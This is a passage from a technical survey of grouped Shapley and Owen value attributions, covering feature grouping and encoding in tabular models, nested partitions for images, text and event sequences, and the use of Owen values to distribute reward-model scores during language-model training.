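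An owner who submits every example twice doubles $n_i$ and leaves $c_i$ unchanged, which doubles the approximate value. Han and colleagues' assumption that copies add nothing doesn't hold here, because the utility depends on the mix of data and copies shift the mix towards the copier's data. If $c_i$ is positive, the owner gains by copying, and adding more owners to the market doesn't remove this advantage.

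## Grouping and encoding features in tabular models

The analyst alone decides how to group the columns of a table. Analysts group columns that are correlated, share a meaning, or together encode one original feature. They also group columns when scoring each one separately would take too much computation. These reasons often lead to different partitions of the same table.

### Why analysts group features

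Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend grouping features by type or by statistical dependence. They add that there is no gold standard, and that explaining the same prediction under several groupings may help.

The case for grouping features by dependence is that correlated features split their joint contribution, so each can look unimportant even if together they matter a lot. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that informative features can therefore end up at the bottom of a ranking, below less useful independent features. They form groups using the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that also detects non-linear relationships.

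Grouping by type sorts features by what they mean to people. Jullum and colleagues trained a random forest on 10,302 car insurance records to predict whether a customer would make a claim, and grouped the features into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four with a 27-mile drive to work, personal information raised the predicted risk most. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising, given the long drive and two children who also drive. But the same group contains gender, marital status, income and education, and its score doesn't show which of these mattered, so an insurer worried about discrimination would need a different partition.

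Many models accept only numbers, so analysts often replace a categorical feature such as postcode with one column per category. The column for the category that applies holds 1, and the rest hold 0. This is called *one-hot encoding*. The columns made from one feature clearly belong in the same group, but encoding gives no reason to group anything else.

Computational limits restrict the number of groups but don't determine which features belong in each. Putting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Sampling reduces the need to group features just to save computation. In *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) estimate Owen values by drawing a set of other groups, a set of features within the group, and a row of background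 data together. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the number of samples.

Suppose income and postcode are strongly correlated in the lender's data. Grouping by dependence puts them together, while grouping by purpose puts income under ability to repay and postcode under location. If postcode is one-hot encoded, its columns need a group of their own. Any grouping keeps computation manageable if the number of groups is small.

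### Marginal and conditional explanations

Whether correlation affects the scores at all depends on how the analyst fills in absent features. Write $x$ for the row to be explained, $X$ for a random row from the same population, and $f$ for the model. A *marginal* explanation draws the absent features without regard to the present ones:

$$v^{\mathrm{ME}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]-\mathbb E[f(X)]$$

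A *conditional* explanation draws only values that fit the present features:

$$v^{\mathrm{CE}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]-\mathbb E[f(X)]$$

Suppose a model adds up two standardised features, income and payment record. The table also contains rent and car value, which the model ignores. Income, rent and car value follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and payment record is independent of all three. An applicant is one standard deviation above average on every feature, so the prediction is 2 above average.

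| Feature | Marginal Shapley value | Conditional Shapley value | Conditional Owen value, with rent and car value grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Rent | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Car value | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Payment record | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal scores describe the formula inside the model, and grouping doesn't change them here. The conditional scores give rent some credit because a high rent suggests a high income, and these scores change with the grouping. Miroshnikov and colleagues report the view that conditional explanations may suit scientists who want to understand the data, while marginal ones suit people who must explain a particular model. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues focus on marginal explanations because financial regulation requires lenders to understand how a model uses its inputs.

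One version of TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm, computes neither kind. It fills in absent features using the proportions of training data at each split of a decision tree. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute exactly the same function but get different top-ranked features for a substantial share of inputs. An analyst who compares groupings with this version may therefore also be measuring how the trees are arranged.

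### When the group score equals the sum

Jullum and colleagues' groupShapley is the group Shapley value with conditional explanations. They prove that it equals the summed Shapley value under two conditions. The first is that the model is additive across groups:

$$f(x)=\sum_k f_k(x_{G_k})$$

The second condition is that the groups are statistically independent, but features within a group may interact and correlate. Both scores for group $G_k$ then equal $f_k(x_{G_k})-\mathbb E[f_k(X_{G_k})]$.

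This is because, under the two conditions, a coalition's worth is a sum with one term for each group, and each term depends only on the coalition's members in that group. No dividend then involves players from more than one group, so each dividend is still split equally among its players after grouping.

The income model is additive, but rent and car value are not independent of income. Their Shapley values sum to 0.39, while as a group they get 0.33. If the correlation between each pair is $\rho$ instead of 0.5, and $\rho$ isn't negative, the gap is

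$$\frac{\rho^2}{3(1+\rho)}$$

which is 1/6 for perfect copies but only 0.003 when $\rho=0.1$. Weak dependence between groups therefore does little harm here. Jullum and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated ten normally distributed features. Even with a correlation of 0.87 inside each group, the two scores stayed close as long as correlations between groups were small.

The opposite failure can occur in a model that approves applicants who pass three independent tests, on income, card balances and missed payments. If half of all applicants pass each test, one in eight is approved. An approved applicant's prediction is then 87.5 percentage points above average, and each test has a Shapley value of 29.2 points. The separate values for income and card balances sum to 58.3 points, but the two features get 56.3 as a group. With a fixed baseline applicant who fails all three tests,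 the game would be the box that opens only with all three players, and the separate values would sum to 66.7 points, against 50 for the group. The gap is smaller with average applicants as replacements because passing one or two tests already raises the chance of approval, so the three-way dividend is smaller.

Not every interaction between groups causes a gap. In Jullum and colleagues' linear regressions, products of features from different groups made no noticeable difference, as expected, because the Owen and Shapley values split pairs in the same way. More surprisingly, they report a large gap for a model with non-linear interactions between pairs, even when all features are independent. The exact scores must agree in that case too, because a term with two independent features can only create dividends for those features and for the pair. The reported gap may be an estimation error, since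 they approximated each expectation with 1,000 random draws.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed score, which takes longer to compute and isn't a Shapley value of the game between groups. Lee and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for training data. Features can't regroup for their own gain, but an analyst might choose the partition that gives the most convenient ranking, and the summed score offers some protection against that.

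### Groups that make explanations more stable

Marginal scores can differ greatly between models that make almost the same predictions, a weakness that grouping can reduce. Suppose the correlations among income, rent and car value are 0.99, and the lender retrains the model so that it uses rent in place of income. Predictions for real applicants barely change, but income's marginal score falls from 1 to 0 and rent's rises from 0 to 1. The conditional scores of income and rent both stay near 1/3, changing by less than 0.01.

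Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that two models can have very different marginal explanations even when the difference between their predictions on the data is arbitrarily small. The explanations can differ even if the models agree on every row that could occur, because marginal explanations fill in features without regard to the others. This creates rows that could not occur, on which the models may disagree. Conditional explanations don't have this problem, but they are hard to estimate with many features.

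Their remedy is to group dependent features and treat each group as one player. If the groups are independent, the marginal and conditional quotient games are identical. Each coalition contains only whole groups, so conditioning on the present features does not change the distribution of the absent ones. In the example, the group of income, rent and car value receives an attribution of 1 in both the marginal and conditional explanations, before and after retraining.

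This argument doesn't require the model to be additive, but Miroshnikov and colleagues' corresponding result for summed Shapley values requires additivity across groups. Owen values have the quotient property, so their group totals also agree, and the agreement is approximate when the groups are only weakly dependent.

However, grouping stabilizes only the group totals. Inside the group, the marginal Owen values still move from income to rent when the lender retrains the model, because the feature that the model ignores is a null player. A lender who needs to tell an applicant which of the two mattered still has the same problem. Grouping by dependence can also hide a sensitive feature. If ethnicity is strongly correlated with postcode, the two end up in the same group, and the group's total doesn't show whether the model uses ethnicity directly.

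The features in real tables rarely divide into fully independent groups unless they all go into one group, so the analyst has to choose where to cut Miroshnikov and colleagues' tree of merged features. Larger groups generally leave less dependence between groups, but their scores give less information about individual features. PartitionExplainer, in the widely used SHAP package, can work from a similar tree.

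### Groups derived from the model

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) derives the partition from the model. It puts features in the same group if they interact, directly or through a chain of other features. The resulting groups are *non-separable*, meaning one can't write the model's output as a sum of parts that split them.

Sivill and Flach consider the model $f=X_1+2X_2X_3$, where the features are independent with mean zero and all equal 1 in the row to be explained. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1. They find this misleading, because changing $X_2$ or $X_3$ alters the output twice as much as changing $X_1$ does. Shapley Sets assigns 1 to $X_1$ and 2 to the pair $\{X_2,X_3\}$, without dividing the 2 between the features that jointly produce it. The pair's Shapley values also sum to 2. In general, a group's Shapley values sum to the value Shapley Sets assigns to the group, because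 no interaction crosses a group boundary.

To find the groups, the algorithm takes one feature and tests whether it interacts with all the others taken together. For two sets of features $A$ and $B$, the test is whether

$$\bigl|v(A\cup B)-v(A)-v(B)\bigr|>\epsilon$$

for a small threshold $\epsilon$. If it is, the algorithm halves the set of other features and tests each half, and continues until it has found the individual features responsible. It adds these to the group and then looks for features that interact with the enlarged group. The number of tests grows only slightly faster than the number of features, in proportion to $n\log n$, whereas testing every subset would take exponentially many.

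The partition still depends on the worth function, which the analyst chooses. In the example with income and rent, a fixed baseline leaves every feature in its own group because the model is additive. With conditional explanations, correlation also counts as interaction, so income, rent and car value form one group. The partition also depends on the output scale. In a logistic regression, each feature is its own group on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale all features with an effect form one group, whose score is the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A complex model without additive parts would also give a single, uninformative group on either scale.

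### Regrouping and re-encoding

The comparisons so far change the partition but keep the columns fixed. Re-encoding changes the columns or their values, and therefore changes the game. Some re-encodings are reversible, such as replacing a feature with its one-hot columns, and others discard information, such as replacing exact ages with ten-year bins.

| Change | Prediction for a complete row | Worth of coalitions of columns | Group Shapley values |
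|---|---|---|---|
| Regrouping the same columns | Same | Same | Can change |
| Reversible re-encoding inside one group | Same | Can change | Same |
| Binning values or merging categories | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Group Shapley values do not change under a reversible re-encoding if the analyst keeps the partition fixed and encodes the replacement values in the same way as the row being explained. This is because they use only coalitions that contain all of a group's columns or none of them.

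### Recovering the score of a one-hot feature

Filom and colleagues prove that a categorical feature's marginal Shapley value is the sum of the Owen values of its one-hot columns. They call it a common misconception that adding the columns' Shapley values gives the feature's score. To compute the Owen values, the columns of each categorical feature are put in one group, and each feature that wasn't encoded forms its own group.

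Adding all of a feature's columns to a coalition is equivalent to adding the feature itself, so the quotient game of the encoded model is the same as the original game. By the quotient property, the Owen values of those columns therefore add up to the feature's Shapley value in the original game.

A housing feature with the values "owns", "rents" and "other" shows what goes wrong with plain Shapley values. Take two versions of a model that flags high-income renters:

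- Version 1 flags a row if "rents" is 1 and income is high.
- Version 2 flags a row if "rents" is 1, "owns" is 0 and income is high.

The versions agree on every possible applicant, since nobody who rents has a 1 under "owns". Now explain the flag for a high-income renter, using a low-income owner as the baseline:

| | Housing | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature, either version | 1/2 | 1/2 |
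| Sum of columns' Shapley values, version 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of columns' Shapley values, version 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Sum of columns' Owen values, either version | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In version 2, the Shapley value depends on coalitions that contain the applicant's "rents" column but not the "owns" column. These coalitions describe a person who both rents and owns, and the model's output for such a person has no practical meaning. The Owen value uses some of these coalitions to divide credit among the housing columns, but their effects cancel when the columns' credits are added together.

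### Two ways to record late payments

Analysts also re-encode numerical features. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, consider a lender that counts late payments in two columns. The columns can hold separate counts of payments less than three months late and more than three months late, or the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Both versions contain the same information, and a logistic regression adjusted to either version gives the same predictions.

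For a deliberately extreme applicant with 40 payments more than three months late, the Shapley values of the late-payment columns sum to about 1/2 in the first version and 2/3 in the second. In the first version, the count of shorter delays is 0, as in the baseline, so only one late-payment column matters. That column and income are each enough to push the prediction close to 1, so they share the credit equally. In the second version, both late-payment columns are 40 and either is enough, so together they receive two of three equal shares. The group Shapley value of the late payments is 1/2 in both versions.

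Ratios have a similar effect. In a company bankruptcy example, Chen, Chen and Ye replace retained earnings with retained earnings divided by total assets. The summed score for assets and earnings falls from 0.66 to 0.50, while the group score doesn't change.

This protection depends on the ratio staying inside one group. If a lender replaces card balances with the ratio of card balances to income, the group scores stay the same as long as both features are grouped under ability to repay. If the lender has grouped them by source instead, the ratio combines features from two groups, and the group scores can change.

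Chen, Chen and Ye also object that a summed score can fall when an applicant's record gets worse. In one example, a client has two late payments of 2 units each on the model's scale, and a third feature that lowers the risk. Raising one of the late-payment features from 2 to 4 lowers their summed score from 1.33 to 1.16. The paper calls this absurd, but it is less strange given that the prediction was already close to 1 and could hardly rise, so the scores must keep the same total. With more late payments, the third feature offsets less of the risk and its score moves from −1/3 to −1/6, so the summed score of the late payments must fall to keep that total. The group score stays at 1.00, so it doesn't reflect the worse record either.

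The same problem occurred in a public credit-scoring dataset with ten features. When one of a borrower's late payments moved from the 30–59-day category to the 60–89-day category, the summed Shapley value of the late-payment features fell, but their summed Owen value did not. This is a practical argument for using the Owen value in notices to rejected applicants, because a lender would struggle to defend an explanation in which paying later appears to help.

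### Binning age and merging race categories

Grouping offers no such protection when the re-encoding discards information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested two common re-encodings of this kind on US census survey data from Virginia. The first task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using eight features for 46,144 people. The second was to predict public health insurance coverage, using 16 features for 25,524 people. They used XGBoost, a library that builds predictions from many small decision trees, and computed the scores with SHAP.

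In one set of experiments, a new model was trained for each encoding. Dividing age into bins changed its position in the feature ranking for an individual's prediction by as many as 20 places. When age had ranked first, it often dropped by three to five places. Its average importance rose with the number of bins, as expected, because finer bins preserve more information. The data had eight features, so a shift of 20 places was possible only because one-hot encoding had split the categorical features into many columns. The ranking compared age with individual categories, so it depended on a choice of players even before age was binned.

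A model trained on coarse age bins can't distinguish a 31-year-old from a 39-year-old in the same bin, so a lower score for age may be accurate. These results therefore don't show that SHAP misdescribed any model.

The second set of experiments is more troubling because Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave the explainer. For one person in the income dataset, they divided age into 12 equally wide bins and replaced the exact age with the median age in its bin. Age dropped from first to fifth place. They attribute the drop to binning, which can make an unusual value typical. An age of 30 stands out among older applicants, but "under 50" may describe most of them, so replacing it with a random applicant's bin often changes nothing.

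For race, Hwang and colleagues merged categories. Combining White and Black people into one category in the insurance dataset brought the importance of race close to zero. Yet for at least 98% of people, the scores still added up to the originally predicted class. This check, which they call *fidelity*, is fairly weak. It only tests whether the total falls on the same side of the decision threshold as the original prediction, so it can't detect credit that has moved from race to other features.

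Hwang and colleagues scored race by adding the SHAP values of its one-hot columns, the practice that Filom and colleagues reject. Merging categories also reduces the number of columns, so part of the change in race's score could come from the summing. Owen values would remove that part, but no explanation computed from a column that combines White and Black applicants can reveal whether a model treats them differently.

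A company could choose bins to make a protected feature look unimportant. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits examine how the company prepared its data as well as how the model behaves.

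## Nested groups in images, text and event sequences

If each pixel is a player, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 players. Analysts therefore arrange pixels, words or events into a tree of nested groups and calculate Winter values, which most software calls Owen values. The tree makes the calculation feasible, but it is also a coalition structure, so choosing a tree for speed can change the scores.

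### How PartitionExplainer divides credit

SHAP's PartitionExplainer, a common tool for nested groups, needs a model, a *masker* that hides parts of the input, and a tree that splits each group in two until only single features remain.

The calculation starts with the whole input $N$, whose credit is $v(N)$. To split it into parts $T_1$ and $T_2$, PartitionExplainer runs the model twice, once with only $T_1$ present and once with only $T_2$. $T_1$ gets the average of what it adds alone and what it adds after $T_2$:

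$$\tfrac12\,v(T_1)+\tfrac12\bigl(v(N)-v(T_2)\bigr)$$

$T_2$ gets the rest. The algorithm then splits $T_1$ in the same way, once with $T_2$ absent and once with $T_2$ present, and averages the results. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, write this as a recursion. Let $\Omega_i(Q,T)$ be the credit that feature $i$ gets from group $T$ when the features in $Q$ are already present. If $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and $i$ is in $T_1$, then

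$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)$$

At a single feature the recursion stops, and the credit is the marginal contribution $v(Q\cup\{i\})-v(Q)$.

Each level of a balanced tree has twice as many groups as the level above and twice as many backgrounds $Q$ for each group, so it needs four times as many splits. A tree with $d$ levels of splits has $n=2^d$ features and needs $\tfrac23(4^d-1)=\tfrac23(n^2-1)$ model runs, plus two for the full and empty inputs. The number of runs is therefore quadratic in the number of features, as SHAP's documentation describes it, or equivalently exponential in the depth of the tree, as Rashid and colleagues describe it. This holds only if the tree is balanced, since a tree that splits off one feature at a time needs all $2^n$ coalitions, as many as the exact Shapley value.

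Even a quadratic number of model runs is too many for pixels, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 1.7 billion. PartitionExplainer therefore limits the number of runs. When it reaches the limit, it divides the credit of each unsplit group equally among the group's members. With 1,000 runs, it can split such an image evenly into 32 regions of 1,568 pixels each, but not into 64.

The budget can change the scores as much as the tree does. In the box game with the tree {A, B1}, {B2}, the first split gives 1 to the pair and 0 to B2. If the budget ends there, the pair's credit is divided equally, so A and B1 get 1/2 each. Four more runs change the scores to 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B1. Equal division also breaks the null player condition, because a pixel that the model ignores gets the same credit as every other pixel in its region.

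In practice the algorithm cuts unevenly. Rashid and colleagues describe a strategy that always splits the group with the largest total credit next, so it uses most of the budget on regions that seem to matter. If a region's positive and negative effects cancel, its total is near zero, so this strategy may leave it whole and report almost no credit there.

SHAP's *Partition explainer* page describes dividing a group's credit equally as reasonable for text and images, where it makes sense to credit a contiguous chunk, but sometimes undesirable for tables. SHAP's exact and permutation explainers can follow the same tree without leaving credit on whole groups. With no limit on model evaluations, all three explainers give the same answer.

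### Default trees and hand-made trees

If the analyst doesn't supply a tree, PartitionExplainer uses the masker's default tree. For images, the masker repeatedly halves rectangles along their longer side, regardless of what the picture contains. For text, it joins neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) using quick rules meant to follow sentence structure. For tables, SHAP's default setting clusters the columns by correlation. An analyst who accepts these defaults is therefore grouping features by position, word order or correlation, possibly without knowing it.

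According to SHAP's documentation, the correlation between features is "accounted for" when the tree groups them, because the group's total doesn't depend on what the model does when the masker separates them. This is the quotient property again, which covers only groups in the tree. The documentation also states that linear models get the same scores under any tree, as expected for a game without three-way dividends.

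SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* sets up several trees for one XGBoost model of Californian house prices with eight features. One tree comes from clustering, and one is flat, with no groups. Two more are hand-made:

- House characteristics (bedrooms, rooms, occupancy, house age) and area, which divides into location (latitude, longitude) and neighbours (income, population).
- Activity (income, occupancy, population), material (bedrooms, rooms, house age) and location (latitude, longitude).

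Both are sensible, but occupancy describes the house in one and the people in the other. Suppose the model contains a three-way interaction between income, occupancy and rooms. The trees divide its dividend as follows:

| Tree | Income | Occupancy | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| House characteristics and area | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Activity, material and location | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

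Income gets twice as much of this dividend under one hand-made tree as under the other, with the same model and the same house.

The notebook confirms that the flat tree reproduces the exact Shapley values. It is less informative about the hand-made trees, because both curves labelled "Custom Partition SHAP" in its comparison chart plot the scores from the clustered tree. The code also passes the hand-made trees to PartitionExplainer, which expects a binary clustering in matrix form, so it is unclear whether the remaining plots reflect those trees. SHAP's newer CoalitionExplainer accepts nested groups of any size, but the notebook doesn't use it for these trees.

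The notebook finds that the clustered tree gives scores close to the Shapley values. Its explanation is that a feature's score is bounded by its contribution with all other features hidden and its contribution with all others visible, but this bound doesn't hold in general. In the box game, a key adds 0 when everything else is absent and 0 when everything else is present, yet its Shapley value is 1/6. The scores are more likely close because this model has few strong interactions among three or more features that the tree divides unevenly.

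### Trees built from image content

Halving rectangles can cut a dog in two and join each half to some grass. Rashid and colleagues' method, ShapBPT, keeps PartitionExplainer's recursion and budget but replaces the tree. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

$$(\text{colour range})^2\times\text{area}\times\sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

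where each term refers to the merged region, and the first adds up the squared ranges of the colour channels. Regions of uniform colour and compact shape therefore form early, and the area term keeps the tree roughly balanced. The result is a *binary partition tree*, a structure that engineers originally developed for video encoding.

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts, using between 274 and 621 images per experiment and several kinds of network. They compared it with SHAP's rectangular grouping, with LIME (which fits a simple model to randomly masked segments), and with methods that use a network's gradients, such as GradCAM. ShapBPT performed best on average, and it beat most of the other methods even with 100 model runs.

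Zhou, Xiao and Weng object to rectangles for a different reason. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), they argue that a hierarchy should have the *positive T-property*, which means that if the model assigns a segment to a category, it must also assign every larger segment containing it to that category. The model might classify a rectangle around a dog's face as "dog" but not the larger rectangle containing it, which is full of background. They make the same objection to SLIC, a standard algorithm that clusters pixels by colour and proximity.

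Their own method finds edges in the image and uses them to form small segments. It then shows the model each segment alone, with everything else masked, and merges adjacent segments with similar scores. Since the resulting tree depends on the model, two models explained on the same image can have different coalition structures, which makes their scores harder to compare. ShapBPT's tree depends only on the image.

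Zhou and colleagues prove that this merging guarantees the T-property, but they assume that a merged segment's score is the average of its parts' scores. Neural networks may not behave this way. For example, a model that detects the digit 0 may give each loop of an 8 a high score on its own. Because the scores are similar, the algorithm merges the loops into an 8, which the model may give a low score. The last merges also can't all join similar segments, because they must combine whatever segments remain into one image.

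The T-property is also probably unnecessary. The Owen value is well defined for any partition, and its axioms hold whether or not a dog's face and the rectangle around it get the same label. A hierarchy that violates the T-property may be harder for people to read, but that is a different objection.

Zhou and colleagues also replace the null player condition with a *group dummy* condition, under which every member of a group gets 0 if the group adds nothing. The Owen value fails this condition, although they state that it is the only rule that satisfies it together with efficiency, linearity and symmetry within groups. For example, if one segment adds 1 to the output and another in the same group subtracts 1, the group adds nothing, but their Owen values are 1 and −1. Dividing each group's Shapley value equally among its members does satisfy all four conditions. PartitionExplainer does this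 when its budget runs out.

O-Shap's evaluation covers five image datasets and a table of census data. The main numerical comparison uses ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, and a ResNet50 classifier. (h-SHAP is an earlier hierarchical method.)

| Score (higher is better) | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
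| Weight of the map that falls on the object | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
| Match with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |

O-Shap is clearly ahead on outlines but clearly behind on bounding boxes. The table has no results for the Owen value with rectangles or SLIC, so example heat maps are the main evidence for the paper's central claim about segmentation.

### What the evaluation scores test

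Every score in that table measures agreement with people's annotations. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful explanation highlights the water and gets a low score. A tree that follows colour edges has an advantage because it tends to produce regions shaped like objects, which helps it match people's outlines even if the model relies on something else. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reasons may differ from the outline, but they argue, unconvincingly, that this doesn't bias the comparison because every method is scored against the same outlines.

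For SwinViT, a vision transformer, every method except ShapBPT put considerable weight on the background. Rashid and colleagues treat this as confusion, but the network could have been using the background. Overlap with the object's outline can't show which explanation is right.

Insertion and deletion curves test how the model responds to changes in the image. An insertion curve starts with a fully masked image, reveals pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and records the model's output along the way. A deletion curve starts with the full image and removes pixels in the same order. A good explanation makes the output rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. With ResNet50 on ImageNet-S50, SHAP's rectangles did slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion. ShapBPT's clearest advantage was in overlap with outlines. Zhou and colleagues list a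 perturbation test of this kind among their metrics but don't include it in their main table.

These curves are still a weak guide to the choice of coalition structure, because they use only the order of the scores. In the box game, A's score depends on the grouping, but A always comes first, followed by a key, so every grouping produces the same curves. The curves also depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. Rashid and colleagues used uniform grey for ResNet50, and a half-grey photograph is unlike the images in most training sets.

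In one experiment, Rashid and colleagues replaced the network with an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible, which removes any doubt about the model's reasons. This game is additive, so the exact scores are the same under every tree, and any difference between trees comes from the limited number of model runs. ShapBPT's advantage here therefore shows that it reaches the right answer with fewer runs, but can't show that its groups are better. Rashid and colleagues describe the tree as an accelerator, which is the claim this experiment supports best.

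Twenty graduate students also ranked four heat maps for each of four images by how much each helped them understand the prediction. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, GradCAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%. Only the difference between ShapBPT and the rectangles was clearly significant. The students said they liked ShapBPT's crisp, uncluttered maps. The study didn't test whether the maps helped them predict what the model would do.

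### Events in a network and days in a forecast

Sequences of events often come with obvious groups. In Sussek and Heindorf's changing networks, for example, each event is a group of features. To measure fidelity, Sussek and Heindorf keep only the highest-scoring parts of the input and check how close the prediction stays to the original. Across their datasets and measures, the explainer that scores features had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.19 for the one that scores whole events and 2.92 for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage comes from using features as the players, because an explanation can then be smaller, keeping an event's timestamp and dropping the rest. But scoring features is much slower, at about 50 seconds per event, so they do it only for the three most important events.

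More persuasive evidence came from an error in a widely used implementation of TGAT, a network that predicts from the time gaps between events. On artificial data in which every gap was the same, TGAT accurately predicted the absolute time, which it should have been unable to work out. The event scores pointed to one event, and the Owen values within it pointed to the features of its source node, which were all zero and should have carried no information. Sussek and Heindorf then read the code and found that it fills in missing neighbours with fake events at time zero. When a node had no real neighbours, the network could recover the time from the gap back to zero.

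The researchers used the scores to find a fault that they could verify in the code, so this test didn't depend on anyone's view of what makes a good explanation. They didn't check whether ungrouped Shapley values would also have led them to the fault. But grouping made the search practical, because they could find the event first and then examine its parts.

In forecasting, the groups can be stretches of time. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, predict a week of hourly electricity demand in Germany from the previous week. One of their explainers divides past demand into seven groups, one per day, and treats each outside variable, such as temperature, as another group. This was about 140 times faster than scoring every input separately with SHAP's permutation explainer. Each group is a single player, so the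 method doesn't score the individual hours within a day.

On the real data, the two explainers gave similar results even though they used different players. A third method, SHAPformer, gave past demand much more importance. It uses a network trained to predict from incomplete inputs, so it can leave out absent groups without filling in replacement values. Here, changing both the model and the treatment of absent inputs affected the attributions more than changing the groups did.

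Hertel and colleagues also used artificial data for which they could calculate the correct importance of each variable. SHAPformer came closest to these values, although it underestimated the effect of the month. The correct values describe the process that generated the data, and a network may have learned something slightly different, so attributions that differ from them could still describe the network accurately.

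### Scoring words and sentences

Text has natural groups at several levels, and methods combine them differently. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores the source text behind a language model's response. It measures a sentence's contribution by summing the Shapley values of the sentence's tokens over every token in the response. Additivity justifies the sum over response tokens, because each one defines a separate worth function for the same players. The sum over source tokens, however, can differ from the sentence's group Shapley value. This difference affects what readers of an explanation conclude about the model, and it can affect the model itself if the scores are used as training rewards.

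### Owen values as training rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* trained on people's preferences scores each finished response, and the language model learns to produce responses with higher scores. A single score gives little indication of which words contributed to it. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides this score among parts of the text. The players are tokens in short responses, grammatical phrases in longer ones, and sentences in the longest. The worth of a coalition is the reward model's score for the text with the absent parts left blank.

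The method approximates the Shapley values with SHAP's Owen values, so the coalition structure affects the attributions through both the choice of players and the tree that groups them. Each player's reward is assigned to its last token. In one film review, "powerful" received +2.2 and "moving" +4.0 as separate tokens. If "powerful and moving" were one player, its entire reward would be assigned to "moving".

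Cao and colleagues prove that their method doesn't change which language model is optimal. By efficiency, the rewards within a finished response add up to the original score, so every response is worth the same as before. The proof works for any efficient rule and any grouping, and therefore gives no reason to prefer one. It also covers only the optimum, which real training rarely reaches. Average rewards after training were:

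| Task | Whole reward at the end | Equal reward for every token | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

All three methods give each response the same total, so the large differences in scores come from how they distribute it. The scores come from the reward model that the training optimised. In separate comparisons, language model judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61% of the time and its answers to instructions 56% of the time, which suggests a real but smaller improvement.

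There is less evidence about the effect of grouping itself. In summarization, using phrases or tokens as players led to similar rewards, but 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU hours with phrases and 48 with tokens. Cao and colleagues had enough compute for only one run of the token version, so they compared single runs. They call the segmentation a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose based on performance and compute requirements. That is reasonable if the aim is a higher reward, but attributions based on a segmentation chosen this way won't necessarily credit the right words.

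Another difficulty is that reward models learn from complete responses, while SCAR uses them to score text with gaps. Owen values reduce the number of such texts without removing them, and Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, nevertheless presents SCAR as a solution after criticising earlier methods for scoring unfinished text of a kind the reward model never saw in training.

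In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) train language models to write product searches, with the quality of the search results as the reward. They avoid the most fragmented texts by evaluating only unbroken runs of phrases. In one example, adding "coats" to the two phrases before it raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.72. A phrase's score is the unweighted average of such increases over all the unbroken runs it can extend, up to a maximum length.

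Nath and colleagues call these scores Owen values, but there is no partition behind them, and they needn't add up to the reward. If the box game's players appear in the order B1, A, B2, the scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, for a total of 4/3. The rule is closer to C-Shapley, which also uses connected coalitions. Nath and colleagues rescale the scores so that the average training signal per token equals the response's *advantage*, meaning how far it did better or worse than other responses to the same prompt:

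$$A_t=L\cdot\frac{\phi_t}{\sum_{s}\phi_s}\cdot\hat A$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $\phi_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $\hat A$ is the response's advantage. When the response is worse than average, $\hat A$ is negative, so if the scores are positive, this formula most strongly discourages the most useful phrase.

The method nevertheless learned quickly, reaching a search quality of 85% in about 400 training steps, while GRPO, a standard algorithm that gives every token the same signal, needed more than 800 to get close. Nath and colleagues checked the scores against how well each phrase worked as a search by itself. The correlation was 0.289, compared with 0.078 for scores based on the network's attention. This check favours their method somewhat, because a phrase's performance by itself is one of the numbers averaged to produce its score. It is also a weak test of interactions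 between phrases, the part of the reward that depends on how the analyst groups them.

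## Neurons, attention heads and other model components as players

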